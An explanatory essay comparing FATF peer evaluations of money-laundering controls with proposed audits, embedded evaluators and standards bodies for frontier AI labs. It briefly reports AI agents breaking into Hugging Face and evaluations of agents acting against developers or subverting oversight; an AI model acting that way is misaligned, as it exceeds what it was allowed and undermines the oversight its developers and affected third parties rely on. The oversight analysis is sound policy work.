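# What peer evaluation in financial crime control teaches about mutual audits of AI labs

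## How countries inspect each other's money laundering controls, and how AI labs are checked today

Money laundering is the process of making the proceeds of crime look like legitimate income. A drug trafficker cannot easily buy a hotel with a warehouse full of cash, because the seller's bank or the tax office may ask where the money came from. So the trafficker deposits the cash in accounts, moves the money through companies and across borders until it is hard to trace, and then spends it openly. Governments fight laundering largely by requiring banks to find out who their customers are, keep records, and report suspicious transactions.

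A trafficker whose own country has strict banks can route money through a country with lax ones, and the strict country's banks then receive it as a routine foreign transfer. The lax country may even profit, since it collects the deposits and fees while other countries live with the trafficking. Governments therefore care a great deal about each other's banking rules. Since 1989 they have worked on them together through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose members inspect one another and publish the results. Several people have proposed the same kind of inspection for the companies that build the most capable AI models, or for the governments that oversee them.

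### What FATF is and how it inspects a country

*The Financial Action Task Force* (Turner, 2015) traces the task force (FATF) to the 1989 Paris summit of the G7, the group of large rich democracies. The G7 and the European Commission set it up, initially as a one-year project, to coordinate action against drug money. In 1990 FATF published its first report, with an analysis of how launderers work and 40 recommendations for national laws, banks and cross-border cooperation.

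Those 40 Recommendations have been revised several times and are still the standard. Members extended them to the proceeds of other serious crimes in 1996 and to terrorist financing in 2001, and the current text also covers the financing of weapons of mass destruction. According to CTIF-CFI's *FATF*, a summary by the Belgian office that handles banks' reports of suspicious activity, the Recommendations apply to casinos, estate agents, lawyers and accountants as well as banks. Many are broad. Under one, countries need only ensure that financial secrecy laws don't get in the way of the rest, and each government decides what to change.

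FATF has 40 members, according to the Austrian Finance Ministry's *Financial Action Task Force*, and reaches most other countries through regional bodies that apply the same standard. Turner puts the total at more than 190 jurisdictions. No treaty obliges any of them to take part. Turner argues that FATF's success in aligning national laws shows that informal standards can serve the same purpose as a treaty. But similar laws are a modest measure of success, since a country can copy a statute and never enforce it.

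In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries inspect a country against the FATF Recommendations and write a report with ratings. The plenary, the meeting of all FATF members, adopts the report, and FATF publishes it. The country then reports on what it has fixed, a stage called follow-up. Regular follow-up is lighter, and enhanced follow-up is for countries that did badly. The weakest cases go to the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), which recommends to the plenary whether to name a country publicly. FATF's public grey list names jurisdictions under increased monitoring, which have agreed to an action plan. Its public black list names high-risk jurisdictions against which FATF calls on all countries to act.

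FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes a process that takes up to 18 months. FATF's President appoints a team from a pool of trained national experts, and the assessed country has no say in the choice. The team spends about four months checking the country's laws against the Recommendations to rate technical compliance, meaning whether the required laws and institutions exist. After identifying the country's main risks, the team visits, mainly to assess effectiveness, meaning whether the system produces results in eleven areas that FATF calls Immediate Outcomes. The burden of proof is on the country, so a control earns no credit unless officials can show that it works. The country may comment on the draft and argue its case in person, and independent reviewers also read it, but the assessors alone decide the text and the ratings they propose. The plenary, which meets three times a year, debates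 the draft and can overrule the assessors only by consensus. The assessed country has no vote. FATF usually publishes the report two months later.

These inspections used to focus mainly on laws. FATF shifted the emphasis to effectiveness after learning that having laws on the books was not enough. Meeting the letter of a standard without achieving its purpose is usually called box-ticking.

### Who checks AI developers in late 2026

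Checks on AI begin with the companies' own commitments. Frontier developers, or labs, are companies that build models at or near the most capable level. Many publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023, and there were twelve by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

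A typical framework sets a threshold and a response to crossing it. In the version METR compared, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and reaching it required stronger safeguards. But the twelve documents differ considerably. Nine set capability thresholds of this kind, and eight describe conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Cohere's deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, while Google DeepMind's includes models that manipulate people or act against their developers' intentions. Two companies can therefore both keep their commitments while having promised quite different things, whereas FATF members are all assessed against the same Recommendations.

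The first legal duties build on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, commits its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In both cases the company still sets its own limits, but the California law makes it illegal for a developer to ignore the framework it has published.

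OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) list the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and three private evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, among the testers of its o3 model.

Until recently, though, outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this misses so much. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use. Apollo does this kind of work for a living, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but an incident in July 2026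 supports its argument. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Apollo points out that the trouble arose far too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch it.

The industry's response is to embed assessors, outside evaluators who have continuing, staff-like access inside a lab. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this in September 2026, citing the supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic signed up the consulting firm Accenture that month, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there was no settled system for funding them. In October, Anthropic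 gave a METR team employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the evaluator's right to explain publicly the limits on its work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access", but researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that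 the assessors had narrow scopes and could not see the company's internal chat. Apollo's team must also bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without OpenAI's advance approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Publication has been harder to agree on than access. Both companies endorsed editorial independence for evaluators in September. But in the negotiations that followed, they sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that findings would expose trade secrets.

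In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine the risk that AI agents working inside those companies act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where the text notes it, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. In November, METR reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the start, but readers still have to trust that the evidence supports the conclusions.

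*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. Part of the argument concerns capture, in which inspectors come to serve those they inspect. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, though its frankness about its redactions counts somewhat against the charge. Gyges's other point, that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has inside the company, is harder to answer.

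Governments are not in a much stronger position. The British institute can test what companies choose to send it, and in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). In the United States, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord that month on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves". In October the administration's new AI task force told the labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

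Deadlines followed in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The hiring deadline therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors might use. The companies write those standards themselves, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

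*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) defines four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor must take on the company's word. It places the best practice of that time at the lowest level and describes the top two as not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The embedded programmes of the autumn are a step towards the second level, which calls for more non-public information and less reliance on company statements. The size of that step depends on contracts that the companies largely control.

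### The problem the two fields share

A made-up example shows why promises alone do so little in either field. Suppose ten countries can each spend 3 units a year on controls, and each country's controls prevent 10 units of harm, spread evenly over all ten. A country that acts alone spends 3 and avoids 1 unit of harm. If all ten act, each spends 3 and avoids 10, which everyone prefers. But any one country could then stop, save 3, lose only 1, and come out 2 ahead. Economists call this free riding. With money laundering, the temptation is stronger than in this example, because the lax country also attracts the business that the others turn away.

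AI developers face a similar tradeoff. Careful testing slows a lab down in a race, while the harm from skipping it falls mostly on others. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents. A lab that slows down while its rivals do not may lose its lead without making the world much safer.

Countries and labs that agree to be careful are still tempted to cheat, because cheating can be hard to notice. A country can pass every required law and never bring a case. A lab can run the tests it promised without trying hard to draw out what the model can do, and only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared address that problem. Inspection is supposed to distinguish careful countries and labs from careless ones, which look much alike from outside.

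FATF members inspect one another's money laundering controls. The private evaluators now working inside AI labs are third-party auditors, neither rivals of the labs nor part of a government. Peers know the work and lose out if someone else free-rides, but they may go easy on each other, expecting the same in return. Among AI labs, they would also be competitors with access to each other's buildings. According to Reuters, the labs worry that even neutral evaluators could pass secrets to a rival, and the safeguards under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work. Labs would find it much harder to accept an inspector employed by a rival.

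Could AI labs inspect each other, or could states examine how well other states oversee their AI developers, much as FATF members examine each other's supervision of banks? In either case, the inspection has to be credible enough that someone who trusts neither the inspector nor the inspected could still rely on the result.

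## Deciding who is inspected: companies or countries

FATF inspects governments, and each government inspects the banks on its own territory. Anyone adapting FATF's model to AI must first decide whether to keep this two-level design or inspect the companies directly.

### What FATF gains and loses by inspecting governments

If a bank opens accounts for shell companies without asking who owns them, its national supervisor can demand the customer files and question the staff. *Preventing Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, a World Bank guide, lists the authority to compel documents and oral evidence among the powers a supervisor should have. Foreign experts have no such authority, and giving it to them would take a treaty or a change in the law of every member country.

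Governments take part in FATF on the basis of a political promise, set out in its *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019). A legal commentary, *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020*, describes the previous version of that text as formally non-binding. The international promise can be this loose because national law provides the compulsion.

Inspecting countries rather than companies also keeps the number of participants small. If 200 countries had 100 banks each, a central inspectorate would have to visit 20,000 banks, while FATF and its regional partners would have to visit 200 governments. FATF's plenary also decides by consensus, which is workable with about 40 members but would not be with thousands of banks.

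The drawback is that the assessors do not see for themselves how a bank behaves. According to slides FATF prepared for a workshop in Thailand, the average visit lasts ten business days or more, including seven or eight days of meetings with public agencies and private firms. The assessors hear about the bank with the shell companies from its supervisor or, if the bank is on the agenda, from its own staff. They can ask how many banks the supervisor examined last year and what fines it imposed. But if the supervisor missed the shell companies, its records won't show them. This kind of evaluation can therefore identify a supervisor that does little much more easily than one that examines many banks but checks the wrong things.

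In principle, the legal advantage carries over to AI, because a government can force its own labs to open up to inspection, while a rival lab or a foreign state cannot. But many governments have yet to take that power. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the US order of June 2026 offers national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but companies can decline, and the order does not let the government approve or block a launch. Officials had still stepped in twice by mid-July to restrict or delay access to new models, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. Foreign inspectors would struggle to rate oversight like that because there is no rule to compare it with, but they could report that the rule is missing, which might do some good.

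A central inspectorate could visit all twelve companies in METR's comparison of safety frameworks, so inspecting governments instead would save little work. Inspectors would also lose their direct view of the labs, which matters more when a few companies account for most of the risk.

Countries with frontier AI developers also have few peers, whereas every FATF member has banks and will eventually be inspected itself. Inspectors from countries without a frontier developer would have less reason to go easy on their hosts, since they would expect no favour in return. But they would also know less about frontier labs, and the labs' home governments would worry about what information they took home.

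### How regional bodies brought in more than 200 jurisdictions

FATF membership is fairly exclusive. U4's *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a research brief on how poorer countries deal with FATF, explains that a new member must be "strategically important", which can mean having a large population, a large economy or a developed banking sector. Two members are organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council.

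Other countries take part through nine regional bodies, such as the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering and the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force. Each body evaluates its own members by FATF's method and publishes the results. They also supply inspectors. The Asia/Pacific Group, for example, trains lawyers, financial regulators and police from its member countries every year. FATF and the nine bodies together cover more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF's *Supporting the Global Network to strengthen the fight against illicit finance* (2025).

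Countries join partly because they can be penalized for staying out. According to U4, the grounds on which FATF can refer a country to its review group (ICRG) include a poor evaluation, failure to take part in a regional body, and delaying publication of the country's own report. A small state that avoids inspections can therefore end up on the same path to the grey list as a state that failed one.

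Most of these countries have little say in the rules. The members decide by consensus in the plenary, so each effectively has a veto, while the regional bodies can attend and comment. The African Union complained in 2019 that South Africa was the only African country in FATF, and some scholars argue that the Recommendations suit rich countries' financial systems. Defenders reply that giving every jurisdiction an equal vote could weaken the standards. Both sides may be right, because a small group can agree on a demanding standard, but countries that had no part in writing it have less reason to care about it.

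An AI scheme could grow in the same order, with a core group first and regional bodies later. But while every country has banks, a regional AI body in, say, the Caribbean would have no frontier developer to inspect. It could examine how its member governments handle AI systems built elsewhere, or whether large data centres on their territory train models for foreign companies. Those reviews would be useful, but they wouldn't assess whether a lab is safe.

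### Proposals to inspect countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) works out the two-level design for AI in some detail, borrowing from FATF and the United Nations agencies for aviation and shipping. The paper proposes an International AI Organization that certifies countries. Governments would agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI. Each government would regulate its own labs, and the organisation would check whether governments did so properly. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

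The usual difficulty with international penalties is that each country would rather leave the punishing to others. The proposal addresses this by allowing a country to lose its own certification if it fails to enforce the import ban. States would then have to coordinate to avoid punishing a violator, rather than to punish one.

Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries mainly to protect labs' secrets. They warn that some states might use the international organisation to get at those secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sends its own inspectors into nuclear facilities. Under the AI scheme, only the home regulator would normally deal with a lab, so a country with a leading lab would not have to let in foreign inspectors who might steal its technology. Countries without the staff to monitor companies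 could ask the organisation to do it for them. The usual drawback is that the organisation would learn about the leading labs mostly from the governments that have the most to gain from their success.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is less definite. One of its four possible institutions is an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues compare it to FATF, the aviation agency and the IAEA, but FATF inspects governments while the IAEA also inspects facilities, so the comparison leaves open who would inspect whom. They also expect difficulty persuading countries to take part and keeping standards up to date with fast-moving technology. Three people, including Trager and Ho, co-wrote both papers, so the two should not count as wholly independent support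 for the FATF model. Several authors of the second paper worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

Others see FATF mainly as a way for a small group of rich democracies to start something that later becomes global. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, applies this idea to the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in May 2023 and which produced a set of principles and a code of conduct for companies that October. Shankar wants the new government AI safety institutes to act like financial intelligence units, the national offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious activity. This comparison overstates the institutes' powers, because banks must by law report to a financial intelligence unit, while the British institute depends on what companies choose to send it.

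Shankar acknowledges that the analogy has limits. FATF has drawn criticism for piling up requirements and reacting slowly to new methods of crime, and its lists work because a listed country can lose foreign money. No equivalent penalty exists for AI. Governments could perhaps restrict a country's access to advanced models or cloud computing, but the G7 would first have to agree on much more AI policy than it has so far. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) also cites FATF, as proof that the G7 can create standards that countries cannot safely ignore, but the standards it proposes would mostly cover competition and market conduct.

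*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, goes furthest in letting companies into a FATF-style body. The forum would sit under the G20, which includes China, and would not be created by treaty, partly because the United States is reluctant to ratify treaties. Its members would review each other's domestic regulators. Companies that use more than a set amount of computing power to develop AI would be full voting members and would together hold one third of the votes. States would hold the rest, and a state's share would grow with the number of qualifying companies on its territory.

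Under this arrangement, a government would gain influence by hosting labs, whether or not it supervised them well, and the labs would vote on the standards that inspectors use to judge the labs' own regulators. SCSP wants governments to pay most of the budget to guard against capture. But the labs would hold a third of the votes, so if they voted together, they would decide any question on which the states split evenly.

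Shlomit Wagman chaired FATF's Risk Group, headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and has evaluated national systems. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), Wagman argues that nuclear arms control is the wrong model for AI. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes, with identifiable facilities and tests that others could verify. Advanced AI is much more like banking, because private companies build it on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world.

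Yet Wagman departs from FATF's two levels by proposing that independent panels assess companies directly, as well as states. The panels would include experts from government and industry, and their results would affect market access. Their criteria would be based on shared norms and would concern real outcomes, since technical rules would be out of date within months. Wagman's short essay does not explain what would give a panel the right to enter a company, or how industry experts would avoid judging their competitors. A government could grant the right of entry by law, but the scheme would then depend on governments.

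### A FINRA for AI

The idea with the most momentum in 2026 is an industry-funded inspectorate, which involves no peer review. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a similar standards body for AI, which would oversee his own company among others.

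The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, and its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would then test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, working with federal agencies where national security was at stake. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger warranted it.

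Under this plan, the body's own staff would test the models, perhaps with outside auditors. Nobody from OpenAI would inspect Google, although rival firms do inspect each other in some industries, such as American nuclear power. Labs therefore would not have to fear an inspector employed by a competitor. The inspectors would also examine the models directly, which a FATF team would not.

Hassabis's proposal got a surprisingly warm response from his rivals. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports praise from Sam Altman and Elon Musk and an endorsement from Microsoft's chief executive. According to Axios, Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a stricter option, a federal agency that could block releases from the first day. Altman has suggested a US-led international forum that would certify both countries and companies, using access to models and markets as leverage. His suggestion is closer to Trager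 and colleagues' plan than to FINRA.

The case against rests partly on FINRA's own record. Kahn describes a rule that lets FINRA mark high-risk brokerages as "restricted". In the rule's first year, FINRA applied the label to no firm, while SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises securities lawyers, and a new power may take a year to use, so this evidence is only moderately strong. A criticism from Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, is more damaging. He says the fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts a voluntary start as pragmatic but wants a precise timetable for making the scheme mandatory and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

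Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, see the closest parallel in credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's remedy is a board with more public members than industry members, but the public members can also acquire conflicts of interest. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would therefore keep industry money out of standard-writing and let companies pay for shared testing equipment instead. They would also put funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, into the same multiyear agreement, so that a lab could not quietly withdraw either. This would be better than the present arrangements, in which each lab decides what outsiders see.

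They raise two further problems. A single body with early access to every lab's models would be one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would also hesitate to accept an American body, funded by American companies, as the judge of whether those companies' products are safe.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis worries more about the government than about the companies. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, nearly every federal agency has answered to the White House, and the Treasury's version of an AI FINRA would report to a Treasury official. Gadinis prefers the model of accounting. For decades the accounting profession ran the international body that wrote its rules. The body became independent of the industry in 2001, after the SEC refused to recognise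 its rules unless it changed. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to its board, but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. This is a good precedent for independent standards, but the body reformed only when a regulator with leverage insisted.

These objections are a reason to combine the two designs. A FINRA-style body, or a federal agency of the kind Amodei wants, would be the national supervisor and inspect the labs directly. Other governments would then inspect that supervisor, as FATF members inspect each other's bank supervisors. Foreign inspectors could examine whether it is too close to the companies that fund it or to the White House, so allies would not have to rely on its own assurances. Most of this work would not require access to any lab's secrets.

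The United States currently has no such supervisor to inspect. Hassabis hoped to launch the new standards body by the end of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). The administration circulated a draft order to create a supervisor, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order stalled. Under the White House plan from December, each company would hire its own auditor.

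### What governments already do together

Governments were cooperating on AI testing before these proposals gained momentum. In November 2024 an international network of government AI institutes held its first meeting, with ten founding members that included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The institutes have run joint exercises in which several of them test the same models and compare methods. These exercises help show whether a test gives the same result when different teams run it or when it is run in different languages, which peer inspectors would need to know. The institutes examine models and tests, but they do not rate how well each other's governments supervise AI companies.

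In February 2025 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process. Companies that choose to take part answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Nobody inspects the companies to check their answers. The answers resemble the paperwork that a country submits in a FATF evaluation before the assessors arrive.

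So governments have a forum, some shared testing experience and a common questionnaire, but they have not committed to undergo inspection, and there are no published ratings. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is also unsteady. Kahn reports that its head resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the job, and that it had reportedly lost influence in fights within the administration over who should lead on AI.

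### Chinese labs, open models and secret projects

Any of these schemes could work tolerably well for an American company that sells access to its models through its own servers. Companies outside this group are harder to cover, and the Chinese labs matter most among them at present. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Kahn described it as almost equal to the best American models.

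An American standards body could reach a Chinese lab only through the American market. Hassabis says its rules could apply to frontier models whatever their country of origin, but a lab that sells only at home, or in countries that disregard the body's decisions, could ignore them. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that it is unclear why China would heed such a body.

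The two-level design would at least give China a role it has accepted before. As a FATF member, China already lets foreign experts assess its bank supervision and publish the result. In an AI version, Chinese officials would inspect Chinese labs, and other governments would assess the officials. China would also help write the rules, and could block them if the new body copied FATF's practice of deciding by consensus.

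It is much less clear what would bring China in. Trager and colleagues suggest withholding chips from uncertified countries, but the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China when they wrote. A threat to cut off supplies has less force against a country that has already lost many of them. An offer to relax the controls might have more, but Washington would have to give up restrictions it wants for military and commercial reasons. China is also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. SCSP had wanted China inside its forum partly because a country left outside can gather others around a rival set of rules. Wagman regards an understanding between the United States and China as essential, though not enough without a broader coalition such as the G20. Without that understanding, a FATF for AI seems unlikely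 to cover Chinese labs.

Open-weight developers publish their trained models, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A supervisor can inspect such a developer before release like any other, but the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards. An import ban would not help much either, because a manufacturer in a certified country could build a downloaded model into its product, and a customs officer could not easily tell.

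Cost is another difficulty. Axios reports that startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder to manage than Google or OpenAI would. Hassabis's plan exempts everyone below the frontier, but its benchmarks are supposed to rise as the best models improve. Ho and colleagues cite estimates, current when they wrote, that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years. If it is dangerous today, it will still be dangerous then unless defences have improved, but it may fall below the threshold and escape inspection. A fixed threshold based on particular dangerous abilities would avoid this, but it would bring in far more developers over time. FATF's advantage of having fewer parties to inspect would then start to matter for AI.

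Nearly all of these designs fail for secret state projects. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector, and hoped that civilian cooperation would be practice for military agreements. Kahn sees the same gap in a FINRA for AI, because a government that never intends to sell its model in the United States has no reason to submit it.

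The two-level design assumes that the government wants to find problems. This is a weakness when the government is the developer, because the supervisor would have to inspect its own employer. A state could also bring a private lab's most advanced work under its direct authority, which might take that work out of the scheme just as it became most dangerous. Wagman's case for the finance analogy rests on AI being a private business, so it doesn't hold for a military project. Nuclear precedents, in which inspectors visit the facility themselves, are more relevant to such projects, and the size of a data centre that can train a frontier model would at least make it harder to hide. A body modelled on FATF would do better to exclude these projects openly than to certify a country as safe when its most dangerous work was never inspected.

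## Writing a standard that tests results as well as rules

Inspectors need a standard to inspect against. It can test whether a government or company has the right rules, or whether those rules work. FATF grades the two separately. It published its first Recommendations in 1990 but only began grading results under a methodology adopted in 2013.

### Two sets of grades

FATF's (2022) methodology for assessors breaks each of the 40 Recommendations into numbered criteria. Under Recommendation 1, which concerns understanding risk, a country must name an authority to coordinate its risk assessments and keep them up to date. Assessors check the criteria one by one and consider only laws in force by the end of their visit, so a bill before parliament doesn't count. The grade depends on how much each gap matters as well as how many criteria the country meets. One gap can justify the lowest grade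 if it affects a large or risky part of the financial sector, while a gap in a little-used service may hardly matter.

Assessors grade effectiveness on 11 Immediate Outcomes, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' proceeds. For each outcome they answer a few broad questions, which FATF calls core issues. FATF tells assessors not to treat these questions as a checklist, and to judge which matter most in each country.

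| Grades for laws and institutions | Grades for results |
|---|---|
| Compliant: no shortcomings | High: outcome achieved to a very large extent, minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant: minor shortcomings | Substantial: achieved to a large extent, moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant: moderate shortcomings | Moderate: achieved to some extent, major improvements needed |
| Non-compliant: major shortcomings | Low: not achieved, or barely, and fundamental improvements needed |

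FATF counts the top two grades on each scale as satisfactory and uses the grades to decide which countries to monitor more closely. On paper, the pass mark is more lenient for results than for rules, because a country can pass on results while still needing moderate improvements.

The 11 outcomes are only steps towards FATF's main aim of protecting the financial system and the wider economy from money laundering and the financing of terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. FATF tells assessors not to grade that aim directly, so a "result" in a FATF report is usually something like a conviction or a correct entry in a company register, rather than a fall in laundering.

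FATF expects a country with weak laws to have weak results, but it doesn't assume that good laws produce good results. Assessors may occasionally find decent results despite weak laws, but they must justify that conclusion in detail. They can note that corruption or weak courts explain a poor grade, but they can't raise the grade to compensate.

### One outcome in detail: who owns a company

Immediate Outcome 5 concerns companies and trusts that hide their real owners. Suppose a detective traces drug money to a company whose only director is a lawyer who signs papers for hundreds of other companies. The detective wants to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. A country can do well on the legal half by requiring companies to record that person, but the results half depends on whether the detective can find out who that person is.

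In the version of the methodology updated in February 2024, assessors had to answer five questions about this outcome:

- How well does the country understand the ways criminals could misuse companies and trusts?
- How well do its measures prevent misuse, including through bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, and nominees, who act for someone else?
- How far can the authorities get accurate and current information about who owns a company, in good time?
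- How far can they do the same for trusts?
- How far does the country penalise people who fail to provide the information?

FATF suggests evidence for each question but doesn't prescribe it. An assessor might ask how often investigators come across shell companies in laundering cases, and what the registry found when it checked its own entries. Other evidence includes how long the country takes to answer foreign police requests, the number and size of fines, and whether companies complied better afterward. If the evidence shows poor results, the assessor looks for the cause. The registry may have too few staff, or may never compare its entries with what banks know about the same companies.

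The *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (FATF, 2022), based on a sample of 59 evaluations, shows how little the legal half reveals. Every FATF member in the sample had a registry with basic company information, as did 93% of the countries in regional bodies. All the countries with a good grade for this outcome used several sources to identify owners, but 84% of the countries that used several sources still got a low or moderate grade. Many of them may have lacked a credible penalty. In 57% of the reports on FATF members, and 73% of the others, assessors gave failure to apply penalties as a main reason that the penalties did not deter anyone.

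### Why FATF began grading results

Assessors in FATF's third round of evaluations, between 2003 and 2012, looked mostly at laws. In *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014) studied that round with the cooperation of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which carries out some of the evaluations. They interviewed officials at FATF and the IMF, examined four IMF assessments closely and visited three countries. They found that the assessments dealt almost entirely with formal compliance and with whether countries appeared to be running the required programmes.

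This produced some strange ratings. Countries with high corruption and large flows of illicit money scored about as well on the core Recommendations as much cleaner countries. Several of the world's most prominent banks repeatedly broke the rules in countries where one would expect the strongest controls. Halliday and colleagues also report that evaluations of Cyprus understated a problem that had apparently been an open secret for years. Readers can't check the Cyprus example because it rests on a confidential document, but the similar ratings for clean and corrupt countries are enough to show that something was wrong.

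FATF's 2022 report lets readers compare jurisdictions' rules with their results under the newer method. It covers the 120 of 205 jurisdictions that had completed an evaluation by the end of 2021.

| | Satisfactory on laws | Satisfactory on results |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 jurisdictions | 76% | 21% |
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| Supervision (legal powers; results) | 88% | 10% |
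| Company ownership | 52% | 9% |
| Financial intelligence (having a unit; using what it produces) | 91% | 28% |

The figure for laws was 36% in 2012, so countries did respond to the inspections. But FATF concluded that many still take a "tick box" approach to passing laws and neglect results.

The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks because FATF updated the legal grades when countries later fixed their laws, while the results grades date from the original inspections. For financial intelligence units, the legal figure at the time of inspection was 79%, not 91%, which still leaves a gap of about 50 points. FATF also describes the overall figures inconsistently, as a share of countries in the text and as an average of ratings in a note to the chart. The broad finding holds despite both problems, but a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

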